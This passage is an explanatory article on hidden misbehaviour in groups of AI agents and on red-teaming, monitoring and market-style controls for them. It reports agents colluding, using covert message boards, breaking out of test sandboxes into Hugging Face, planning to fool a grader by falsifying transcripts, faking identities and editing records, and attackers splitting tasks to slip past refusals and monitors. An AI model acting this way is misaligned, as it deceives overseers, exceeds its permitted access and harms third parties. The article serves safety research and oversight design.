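# Using AI systems to red-team and monitor groups of AI agents

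## What is latent misbehaviour in a group of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps, with little human direction. A coding agent, for instance, receives a bug report, opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and submits a fix, and a person may look only at the end result. Several agents that exchange messages, share resources or build on one another's work form a multi-agent system. One agent might split a software project into parts and hand each part to another agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines interaction to include modifying a shared environment, so two agents that edit the same code repository interact even if they never exchange messages.

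Latent misbehaviour is a tendency to break rules or cause harm that ordinary tests do not reveal but some later condition brings out. For example, an agent might pay valid refunds in every trial, then refuse them once its instructions mention a quarterly savings target. The agent had this tendency during the trials, but none of them mentioned a target. In a group, the condition can be the presence of other agents, in which case testing one agent alone will miss the problem.

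Two kinds of misbehaviour are common in this research. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, as when a coding agent told to make a failing test pass deletes the test. Collusion is coordination that the agents' operators or the rules forbid, as when two shops' pricing agents both keep prices high, and agents can do it without exchanging secret messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes pricing algorithms that spread through German petrol stations from 2017 and raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, but newer models can also collude. Anderson's essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated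 business contest between agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model after Anthropic left out the training it held responsible.

The evidence of what an agent did comes from its transcript, which records the instructions, actions and tool outputs of one run, along with the agent's reasoning if the operator keeps it. A coding agent's transcript would show each file it opened and each command it ran. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is what a model writes before it acts or answers. For example, it might write that the tests cover only three inputs, so three fixed answers would pass. A monitor is a program or model that reads agents' actions, messages or reasoning and flags suspected misbehaviour. For example, a second model might raise an alert whenever an agent deletes a test. Some monitors use anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a recorded baseline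 of normal activity, such as when an agent that usually sends forty messages a day sends four thousand in one night. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find faults before they do harm. A red-teamer might leave a fake password file in an agent's workspace and see whether the agent uses it.

### How misbehaviour stays hidden

A test can miss latent misbehaviour because it never supplies the trigger. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model from Meta, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, and then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When the instructions said that another language model would score the reviews, the model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When the instructions said that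 a human would score them, it never tried. A tester who used only human graders would have missed this behaviour. Because the researchers put the trick into the training documents, the 4% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary model would behave this way.

Ruling such triggers out is harder than it sounds. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, work out the cost for a tester who can run an agent but cannot look inside it. They model the agent's context, meaning everything it has in view when it picks its next action, as a list of at most L entries, each of which can take B + 1 values. To be right about every possible agent, the tester must observe at least

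(B + 1)^L + L − 1

contexts. The proof constructs an agent that passes through every full-length context once before it repeats itself. A tester who stops short of the bound has missed at least one context, and at that spot one can alter the agent so that it does something dangerous. The altered agent and a harmless twin look identical in everything the tester saw. Both get the same verdict, so one of the verdicts is wrong. With ten entries of ten possible values each, the bound is already 10,000,000,009 contexts.

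This worst case concerns an artificial agent and doesn't estimate how often real agents carry hidden triggers. Franco and Gershenson also discuss a softer standard, under which an agent counts as safe if the inputs people are likely to send have only a small probability of leading to a dangerous action within a set number of steps. Ordinary testing can estimate something close to this probability, but they point out that the standard is useless against someone who deliberately searches for a bad input. When many agents work in the same environment, one trigger in it can set them all off together, a risk Anderson thinks developers underestimate.

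Other misbehaviour arises from interactions between agents, so no input to a single agent would reveal it. In a driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one specially trained copy of the language model GPT-3.5 followed the American convention for emergency vehicles (give way to the right) and another followed the Indian one (give way to the left). Each followed its own rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Agents can also pass on problems worse than this miscoordination. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes how an agent that accepts a falsehood from another passes it on with the shared context, while each hand-over may remove the evidence that would expose it. Agents can also influence each other by example. Anderson cites an OpenAI agent that took part in the 2026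 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and, in its chain of thought, gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

A group of agents can also cause harm through their combined actions even when each agent does only what a reviewer would approve. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) uses the term "distributed agent attack" for the deliberate version, in which someone splits a harmful objective into subtasks for separate agents so that each transcript looks benign. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and others with a capable model under strict safeguards and a weaker model under loose ones. Either model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but a user who divided the work between them succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues call this accumulation and reserve "emergent" for behaviour that a group shows but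 none of its members does. Reviewers may find no sign of accumulated harm in any single transcript, whereas an agent that others have led astray will usually do something odd in its own.

### Why safe members can form an unsafe group

Misbehaviour can be divided among agents without anyone planning it. Suppose a town council runs three agents. One publishes the start times of appointments at the municipal clinic, by department and without names, so that patients can pick a quiet hour. Another publishes permit numbers and entry times for the central car park, which serves the clinic, the library and the market, so that drivers can dispute charges. The third publishes a register of permit holders and their permit numbers, so that residents can check when to renew. The council has told all three never to reveal a named person's medical affairs, and each agent follows that rule. But on a slow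 morning with only one oncology appointment, anyone who compares the three pages can make a good guess at who the patient was by finding who drove in just before it.

All three agents would pass if tested alone or in pairs. Without the register there is no name, without the log nothing links a name to a time, and without the schedule there is no department, so the agents break the rule only when all three are combined. Testing every combination is impractical, because twenty agents already form 1,048,575 possible groups.

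*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states this pattern formally. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities, when held together, yield new ones. The closure of a set is the result of applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. The theorem is that a union of safe sets need not be safe. In the council example, the only rule is {s, c, r} → f, where s is the schedule, c is the car-park log, r is the register and f is the forbidden disclosure. The closures of {s}, {c} and {r} add nothing to those sets, but the closure of {s, c, r} contains f. Spera's smallest example needs only two agents with one capability each.

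A computer can quickly calculate a closure from a complete list of rules, but writing that list is hard. Someone at the council would have to think of a car park as a source of medical information before any check could catch the leak. Steps that need several things at once are also common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, though this figure does not measure how often harm occurred. A provisional patent covers his methods, but he does not claim that the underlying observation is new. He notes that security researchers have studied for decades how permissions combine to give access that no single permission grants. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the problem to software engineering work from 1995 onwards on components that pass validation separately but clash when combined.

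*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* proposes that a group's safety largely tracks that of its least safe member. This fits a group with one gullible or faulty agent, but as a general rule it overestimates safety, because the council fails even though none of its agents is weak.

However, groups are not always more dangerous than their members. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He suspects that real attacks gain more from coordination than that comparison implies. The formal argument shows only that safe members don't guarantee a safe group. Experiments and incident reports are needed to determine how often actual groups go wrong.

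### The two papers of 2025

The fullest early statement of the concern is a February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sorted failures by the agents' goals and by how operators intend the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. They listed seven risk factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information and network effects, where a small change in one part of a group alters the behaviour of the whole. They criticised developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, and red-teamers for preparing for malicious human users but not for other agents. They also argued that making each agent serve its owner faithfully is not enough, since the faithful agents of rival owners may still come into conflict.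 They knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had developed dangerous goals or capabilities of its own.

In a paper first posted in May 2025, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat latent misbehaviour as a security problem and count agents that misbehave without anyone intending it among the possible attackers. They distinguish harmful aims that a person gave an agent from those it picked up in training, because the remedies differ. An operator can restrict a malicious user's access, but a harmful aim learned in training calls for a change to the rewards. They also argue that coordination between agents can be indistinguishable from innocent conversation, even to an overseer who sees every message, so monitoring alone may not detect it.

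Anderson argues that the past year's incidents have shown both papers to be right. He works for the foundation that published the first, so he is not neutral, but his claim about testing is easy to check. As of August 2026, he found only two multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that developers publish about their models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

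### Provoking misbehaviour and watching for it

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues place red-team exercises before deployment, in sandboxes (closed test environments where a failure harms nobody), and add continuous monitoring for harmful patterns afterwards. A red-teamer can choose and repeat the conditions, and can push an agent towards a trigger that might not occur in ordinary use for years. But the red-teamer finds only what the chosen conditions bring out, and the sandbox has to contain a realistic group to reveal misbehaviour that arises between agents. A monitor sees the real group under real conditions, but it can act only once something has begun. If it reads one transcript at a time, it will also miss harm that results only from the agents' combined actions.

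Much monitoring is ad hoc, as when an engineer reads a few transcripts after an unexpected bill. Monitoring becomes institutional when it has named overseers, fixed duties, protected records and the authority to intervene. Hammond and colleagues suggest several measures that would help, including logs that reveal tampering, lasting identifiers for agents, and rules that hold organisations responsible for the insecure groups of agents they deploy. They also propose enforced pauses when a group's behaviour crosses a set threshold, modelled on the way financial exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. They warn that closer monitoring also intrudes on the privacy of the people the agents serve.

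Current practice falls short on basic points. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most deployments let agents run under a human employee's or a service's credentials, so after a chain of delegation nobody can tell which agent did what. Who controls the monitors matters just as much. Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. With institutional monitoring, the team running the tests would need an outside overseer's agreement to do this, and the request would stay on record.

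## What have real incidents with groups of agents shown?

Four incidents involving groups of agents became public between November 2025 and September 2026. In the first, human attackers organised the agents. In the other three, agents that were taking tests contacted one another without permission. Incidents are weaker evidence than experiments because they lack controlled conditions and a comparison group, but their outcomes aren't staged, and they also show how the people in charge respond to a warning.

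### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group first had Claude split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. An agent asked to sort a list of staff accounts by seniority, for example, can't tell whether the request comes from a spy or a personnel department. Splitting the work got the group past both Claude's training to refuse harmful requests and Anthropic's monitoring systems.

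Anthropic eventually found the campaign, which it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, so the failure was not total. The case shows that real attackers already exploit monitors that judge each agent's work separately. It is not evidence that agents go astray by themselves, because people planned the attack and the agents followed instructions. Anderson doubts that stricter filters will solve the problem. A developer can block every request in the most dangerous subjects, but attackers may still exploit other subjects. Models whose parameters anyone can download are even more exposed, since they rely on refusals.

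### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its own models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But all of them could fetch software from the same internal package store, and agents had already begun to leave notes for one another there during training. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI gives these dates:

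| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own. | No reported reaction |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package store. | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
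| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the store crash. | After a second alert, responders find the intrusion and rebuild the store. |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board. | OpenAI has resumed its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
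| 19–20 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the attack. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and the team's AI agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had recognised the connection only the day before, when its staff found stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

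*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. At OpenAI's offices, they examined a copy of the second message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

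OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack sped up on 11 July, over 90% quickly joined in.

They also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that derived from its orders. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, in order to get results that would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. If so, testing one agent would have underestimated what the group could do, as well as what it was inclined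 to do.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI says that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues infer a slightly different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, and some experimented with falsifying their transcripts to fool it. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

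Both explanations describe reward hacking, but they have different implications for monitoring. A monitor that watched only the answer keys would have missed much of the preparation, because the agents spent days studying and tampering with the test itself.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's search for a cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Early press coverage made the agents seem more innocent than the transcripts do. Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right that the agent did not aim to cause damage.

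OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. Its figures support the first two. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The misbehaviour was latent, so a tester who gave an agent a solvable task and a small budget would probably have seen no sign of it.

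The combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate. It later reviewed the chains of thought from one of its training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly the same throughout, but that serious cases, such as passing on data, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks that the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool and that later rewards reinforced it. Rebuilding the package store on 6 July therefore removed the message board without changing the agents' tendency to make one, and they had a new one within three days.

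Customers use OpenAI's models under different conditions, however. In experiments OpenAI ran after the incident, the standing instructions and software used in its products cut the models' attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

### Whether OpenAI's monitoring was switched off

Anderson's statement that OpenAI disabled monitoring for these tests is true of only some monitoring. OpenAI said on 21 July that it had deliberately not enabled its deployment safeguards because the test was meant to probe hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day earlier, describes those safeguards, which include monitoring of an agent's whole run. The technical report adds that the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and without the second model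 that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products. At the time, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in its internal coding work, and not in research runs like these. General security monitoring of the research network was on, and it produced all three alerts in the table.

The incident therefore can't show how well the missing monitors work, but it does show how much there was to detect. Agents sent tens of thousands of messages through one store and wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the grader. OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These claims are plausible but flattering, because OpenAI is judging its own monitors on an incident it already understands, and it gives no false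 positive rate.

An earlier alert might not have been enough. On 27 June responders already knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but the test continued. By OpenAI's account, one team had seen the activity in May and responders had identified the first board in June, though Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared that board without detecting it. When staff erased the board by rebuilding the store for other reasons, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this failure to act as much weight as the signs that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

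OpenAI was partly lucky to get the alert of 19 July. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered it, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had already found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

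The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs, asking agents to solve a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents internet access, so none had to escape containment to get online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

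In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had no monitor following the runs in real time. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had similar monitoring in June but let its test continue after an alert. The comparison suggests that the response to an alert can matter as much as the monitor that raises it. It is a little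 unfair to OpenAI, though, because AISI's staff quickly found an attack on a real project, while the activity behind the June alert was inside OpenAI's own network.

The AISI case is weaker evidence about groups than the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the activity came from one agent. But that agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, but this isn't a 21% rate of misbehavior in independent runs, since some of them may have gone wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left behind. Evaluators who treat runs as independent will misjudge the risk whenever agents can leave things for one another.

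The case also only partly fits OpenAI's explanation. Mistakes in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But in other runs, the agents went outside the challenge even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had never told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection, and it doesn't know whether or when they understood that their targets were real.

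### Agents on a public wiki

A fourth case suggests that the message boards were not an isolated incident. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents in another OpenAI evaluation, a timed test with research questions, added thousands of pages to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. OpenAI acknowledged this only in early September, after Reuters reported it. Nobody outside the company has the evaluation's logs, so it is unclear whether any monitor covered these agents.

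Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, worked from an archive of 14,591 page revisions the agents left on the wiki, and later from the wiki's server logs. He estimates that about 876 runs took part, though other ways of counting give 800 to 1,400. The agents settled on shared formats for their notes within a day. They mentioned their own termination in 537 revisions, but did not discuss in any of them whether they had permission for what they were doing.

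Lütje could trace progress for 510 of the agent groups he reconstructed, and those that coordinated more did not reliably get further. The traces are incomplete and don't record whether answers were correct, so he may have missed some benefit. Still, a monitor that looked only for suspiciously good results might have missed the coordination, even though it took place on pages anyone could read.

### Whether misbehaviour spread by example

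Anderson sees correlated misbehaviour in these incidents, meaning that when a situation leads one copy of a model to break the rules, other copies are likely to do the same. Agents can pick up bad ideas from each other, or something in their shared environment can trigger misbehaviour in all of them. Either way, a large group could start misbehaving at once even if none of its members had been hiding a lasting goal. Some developers argue that their models are safe because the models have no such goals, but Anderson thinks this argument would fail here. He also concludes that a monitor should never be the same model as the agents it watches, and should ideally come from a different model family.

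The findings of Wijk and colleagues fit the idea that agents copied each other. About 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack until one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly past 90%. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and many were stuck on the same kind of impossible task, so they may have reacted alike to the news that a method worked, regardless of what their peers did. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same agents the same working method on a board where their peers decline to use it.

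Lütje had the same difficulty interpreting data from the wiki. Of the newcomers who later used the group's labels, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages with those labels, compared with 31.7% of the newcomers who did not use them. He first took this as a sign that the labels spread through reading, but later withdrew that interpretation because agents that behave alike for other reasons could produce the same gap.

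Anderson himself questions how strong the spread was. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers' example may only have justified what it was inclined to do. The 533 agents were therefore a selected group out of tens of thousands, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would follow its peers. Anderson thinks this selection could also explain why he knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the others. He cites research by Papadopoulos and others, who found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to prevent for now, but he suspects that ideas made up for an experiment spread less easily than those that arise in a real group.

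His most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. He argues that an agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit. He also expects the groups that survive repeated clean-ups to be the most persistent. He admits that the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents never aimed at more than passing their test, but their methods escalated from a note about a missing file in May to a break-in at another company in July.

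Anderson also warns developers not to prepare only for collusion, because training agents to resist other agents' influence may lead to conflict instead. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic had several Claude agents work on the same code but told each to convert it into a different programming language. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some wrote malware that copied itself.

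## What would permanent red-teaming and monitoring of agents consist of?

OpenAI's responders found the agents' first message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued. Permanent monitoring would give somebody the job of watching the whole group and the power to stop it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for such a system. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published it in December 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and had much larger networks of agents in mind. The paper reports no experiments and relies mainly on analogies with financial markets, computer security and company law, so any evidence that the measures work has to come from other research.

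### Why the plan is about networks

Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides up the work. A second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. Together they produce a report that none of them could have written alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as a single system that its developer can test.

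The argument is largely economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will prefer cheap specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. General ability could build up slowly in such a network, or jump when someone releases a better program for coordinating agents. The network would have no launch date on which to run the usual tests, and people might not notice that it had become more capable.

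This premise may be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that individual agents have improved rapidly since late 2024, so a single model may become general first. The plan doesn't depend on which happens first, because Tomašev and colleagues want the same controls for groups of weaker agents and groups of fully general ones.

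They propose to run the network as a market, in which agents buy and sell services under rules that an operator enforces. The operator can then influence the group through fees, permissions and penalties without needing to understand how each agent works internally. The idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, which describes a "sandbox economy" of linked markets for agents. The paper also warns that agents act too quickly for people to oversee them in real time, so safeguards must be in place beforehand.

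### The four layers

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules and costs under which agents deal with one another | Controlled links to the outside world, tamper-resistant logs, automatic halts, deposits |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | A working off switch, resistance to malicious instructions, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find and stop what the rules failed to prevent | Live risk indicators, human overseers, red-teaming, forensic tools |
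| Regulation | Bring in authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can hold |

Tomašev and colleagues expect each of these measures to fail sometimes. The measures make up for one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons. If the same AI model certified the agents, monitored them and judged their work, one weakness in it could defeat several measures at once.

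The first layer has a built-in conflict, which the plan calls the leakage problem. A market for agents is useful only if it affects the real world, but every link to the real world is also a possible way out. The package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board was one such link. People would approve payments, code and messages before they leave the market, though the plan acknowledges that a capable group of agents could overwhelm the reviewers with requests or manipulate them.

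### What the monitoring layer does

Monitoring software would track messages, payments and computing power for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of a shared resource. Agents generate far more activity than people can read, so Tomašev and colleagues consider having weaker AI systems watch stronger ones. They add that researchers don't yet know how safe this is when the stronger systems approach general ability.

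They place several independent bodies above the software, staffed by trained and certified people who can investigate the market and intervene. If such a body had been in place, OpenAI's staff could not have decided among themselves on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop. An outsider might have found the alert just as hard to interpret, but would have had less reason to want the test finished.

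The monitors would also study the interaction graph, a map in which each agent is a point and each message, payment or delegated task is a line between two points. They would look for groups that are becoming tightly linked, especially if the group is also gathering resources and solving harder problems than before. The agent that handed out so much of the work on OpenAI's second message board would have stood out on such a map. But agents can copy themselves or work through intermediaries, so one agent can appear as many points. They can also coordinate by watching one another's prices, which leaves no lines on the map.

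Red-teaming would continue for as long as the market operates. Specialised AI systems would attack the market alongside human testers, targeting groups of agents as well as single ones. When an attack succeeds, the operator would fix the fault, halt the affected agents if necessary and recertify them. Reid and colleagues suggest planting a compromised agent among the others to see whether its instructions spread. They also explain why testing once before launch is not enough. A booking agent may pass when it has a handful of rivals, but six months later it may be competing for the same few slots with dozens of agents that have changed their strategies.

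After an incident, investigators would use forensic tools to turn raw logs into a diagram of which action led to which. This works across companies only if they all record the same things, including the instructions each agent received and the tools it used. Better tools would have helped Wijk and colleagues, who could not read all the Hugging Face transcripts themselves.

### Logs, identities, halts and deposits

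All of this depends on reliable records. The plan calls for a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, anyone who recalculates its code will find that it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Such a log would have exposed the agent that edited the record of its earlier activity in the AISI tests. However, the codes can't stop an agent from writing a false entry. Reid and colleagues say much the same of signed records, because a signature commits a company to its version of events but doesn't prove that the events happened. It is therefore safer for the market's own software to write the log than for the agents to write it.

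A log of agents' actions is of little use if nobody knows whose agent took each action. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a permanent, unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agent that it helped create would have the same link. Without identifiers, a banned agent can return under a new name, and one owner can pose as many different owners. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners. They also report that the technical standards for agent identities are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the identities.

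Circuit breakers are automatic halts like the enforced pauses that Hammond and colleagues suggested. In the DeepMind plan, the market would respond in steps. It might first raise fees for a few very active agents or limit how often they can act, and later pause everything that isn't essential. Each halt would be referred to analysts, and business would resume fully once they had classified and contained the problem. The market itself has to enforce the halt, because an agent may not notice that its permissions have changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. Its owner halves the limit partway through, and the agent still closes the deal under the old one.

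Finally, an agent would have to put down a deposit before it accepted high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed. This would give the overseer a great deal of power, and the plan's designers accept that it would need protection against manipulation. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests deposits, made in computing time, but leaves the detailed design to future research.

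Deposits are necessary because reputation alone may not keep agents honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat once for a large gain and start again with a new or damaged identity. Cheating is profitable if the gain is greater than the future business the agent loses plus the cost of starting again. A good reputation gives the agent more business to lose, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more, so there is more to steal. Cheating is more attractive when new identities are cheap. Deposits make it less attractive, but they also make honest work more expensive, which can change how much effort honest agents put into doing it well.

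All four measures are easiest to introduce where one organisation owns every agent. In July OpenAI owned the agents, the network and the package store, and could have set up permanent identifiers and automatic halts without asking anyone. In a market shared by several companies, the companies would have to agree on the measures. On the open internet, according to Reid and colleagues, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to shut them down.

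### A price-fixing case from start to finish

Suppose six haulage firms sell space on their lorries through an online freight exchange that forbids price-fixing. Each firm uses an agent to set its prices and tells it to maximise profit. Over several weeks, the agents learn that their rivals match any price cut within minutes and usually follow a price rise. The cost of sending a pallet from Rotterdam to Munich climbs from €90 to €117, although the agents have never exchanged a message.

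The exchange's log records every price change along with the time and the agent's identifier. If the agents also sell on a second exchange, it may be impossible to trace them there, because each exchange keeps its own records and may use different identifiers. The log also leaves out the agents' reasons for their prices, which are in transcripts on the firms' own computers.

Monitoring software then flags six supposedly independent sellers whose prices have risen together. Detection can stall here because the rise may have an innocent explanation, such as more expensive diesel or honest competitors watching one another. The interaction graph doesn't help, because the agents never dealt with one another directly. Reid and colleagues think this kind of silent collusion is hard to prove afterwards from the outside, but that the agents' chains of thought could reveal it.

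Suppose the alert is convincing enough to trip the circuit breaker, which limits the six agents to one price change a day. This gives the analysts time, but it leaves the price at €117. A full suspension would end the overcharging but leave customers' goods stranded in warehouses, so the person in charge may decide to let trading continue. Even if the exchange suspends the agents, they can keep selling on the second exchange. Halting trading on both would need an arrangement between the operators that doesn't yet exist, and Reid and colleagues think it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering such a halt.

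The human overseers now reconstruct which agent moved first and which ones followed. To find out why, they need the agents' instructions and transcripts. The firms have profited from the high prices and have little reason to hand these over unless the exchange's terms require it. Even complete records may show only that each agent responded sensibly to the other five. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that blame is hard to divide in such cases, and suggest that the law could treat a group of agents like a company, which is liable as a single body for what its employees do together.

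If the overseers find against the firms, the exchange takes their deposits and compensates the customers. But the plan reserves this penalty for malicious or negligent behaviour, and the firms could argue that their agents only responded to market prices. The deposits may also be too small to deter anyone. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for a self-governing market of agents, state the condition for deterrence, which in simplified notation is

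P × D × f > G

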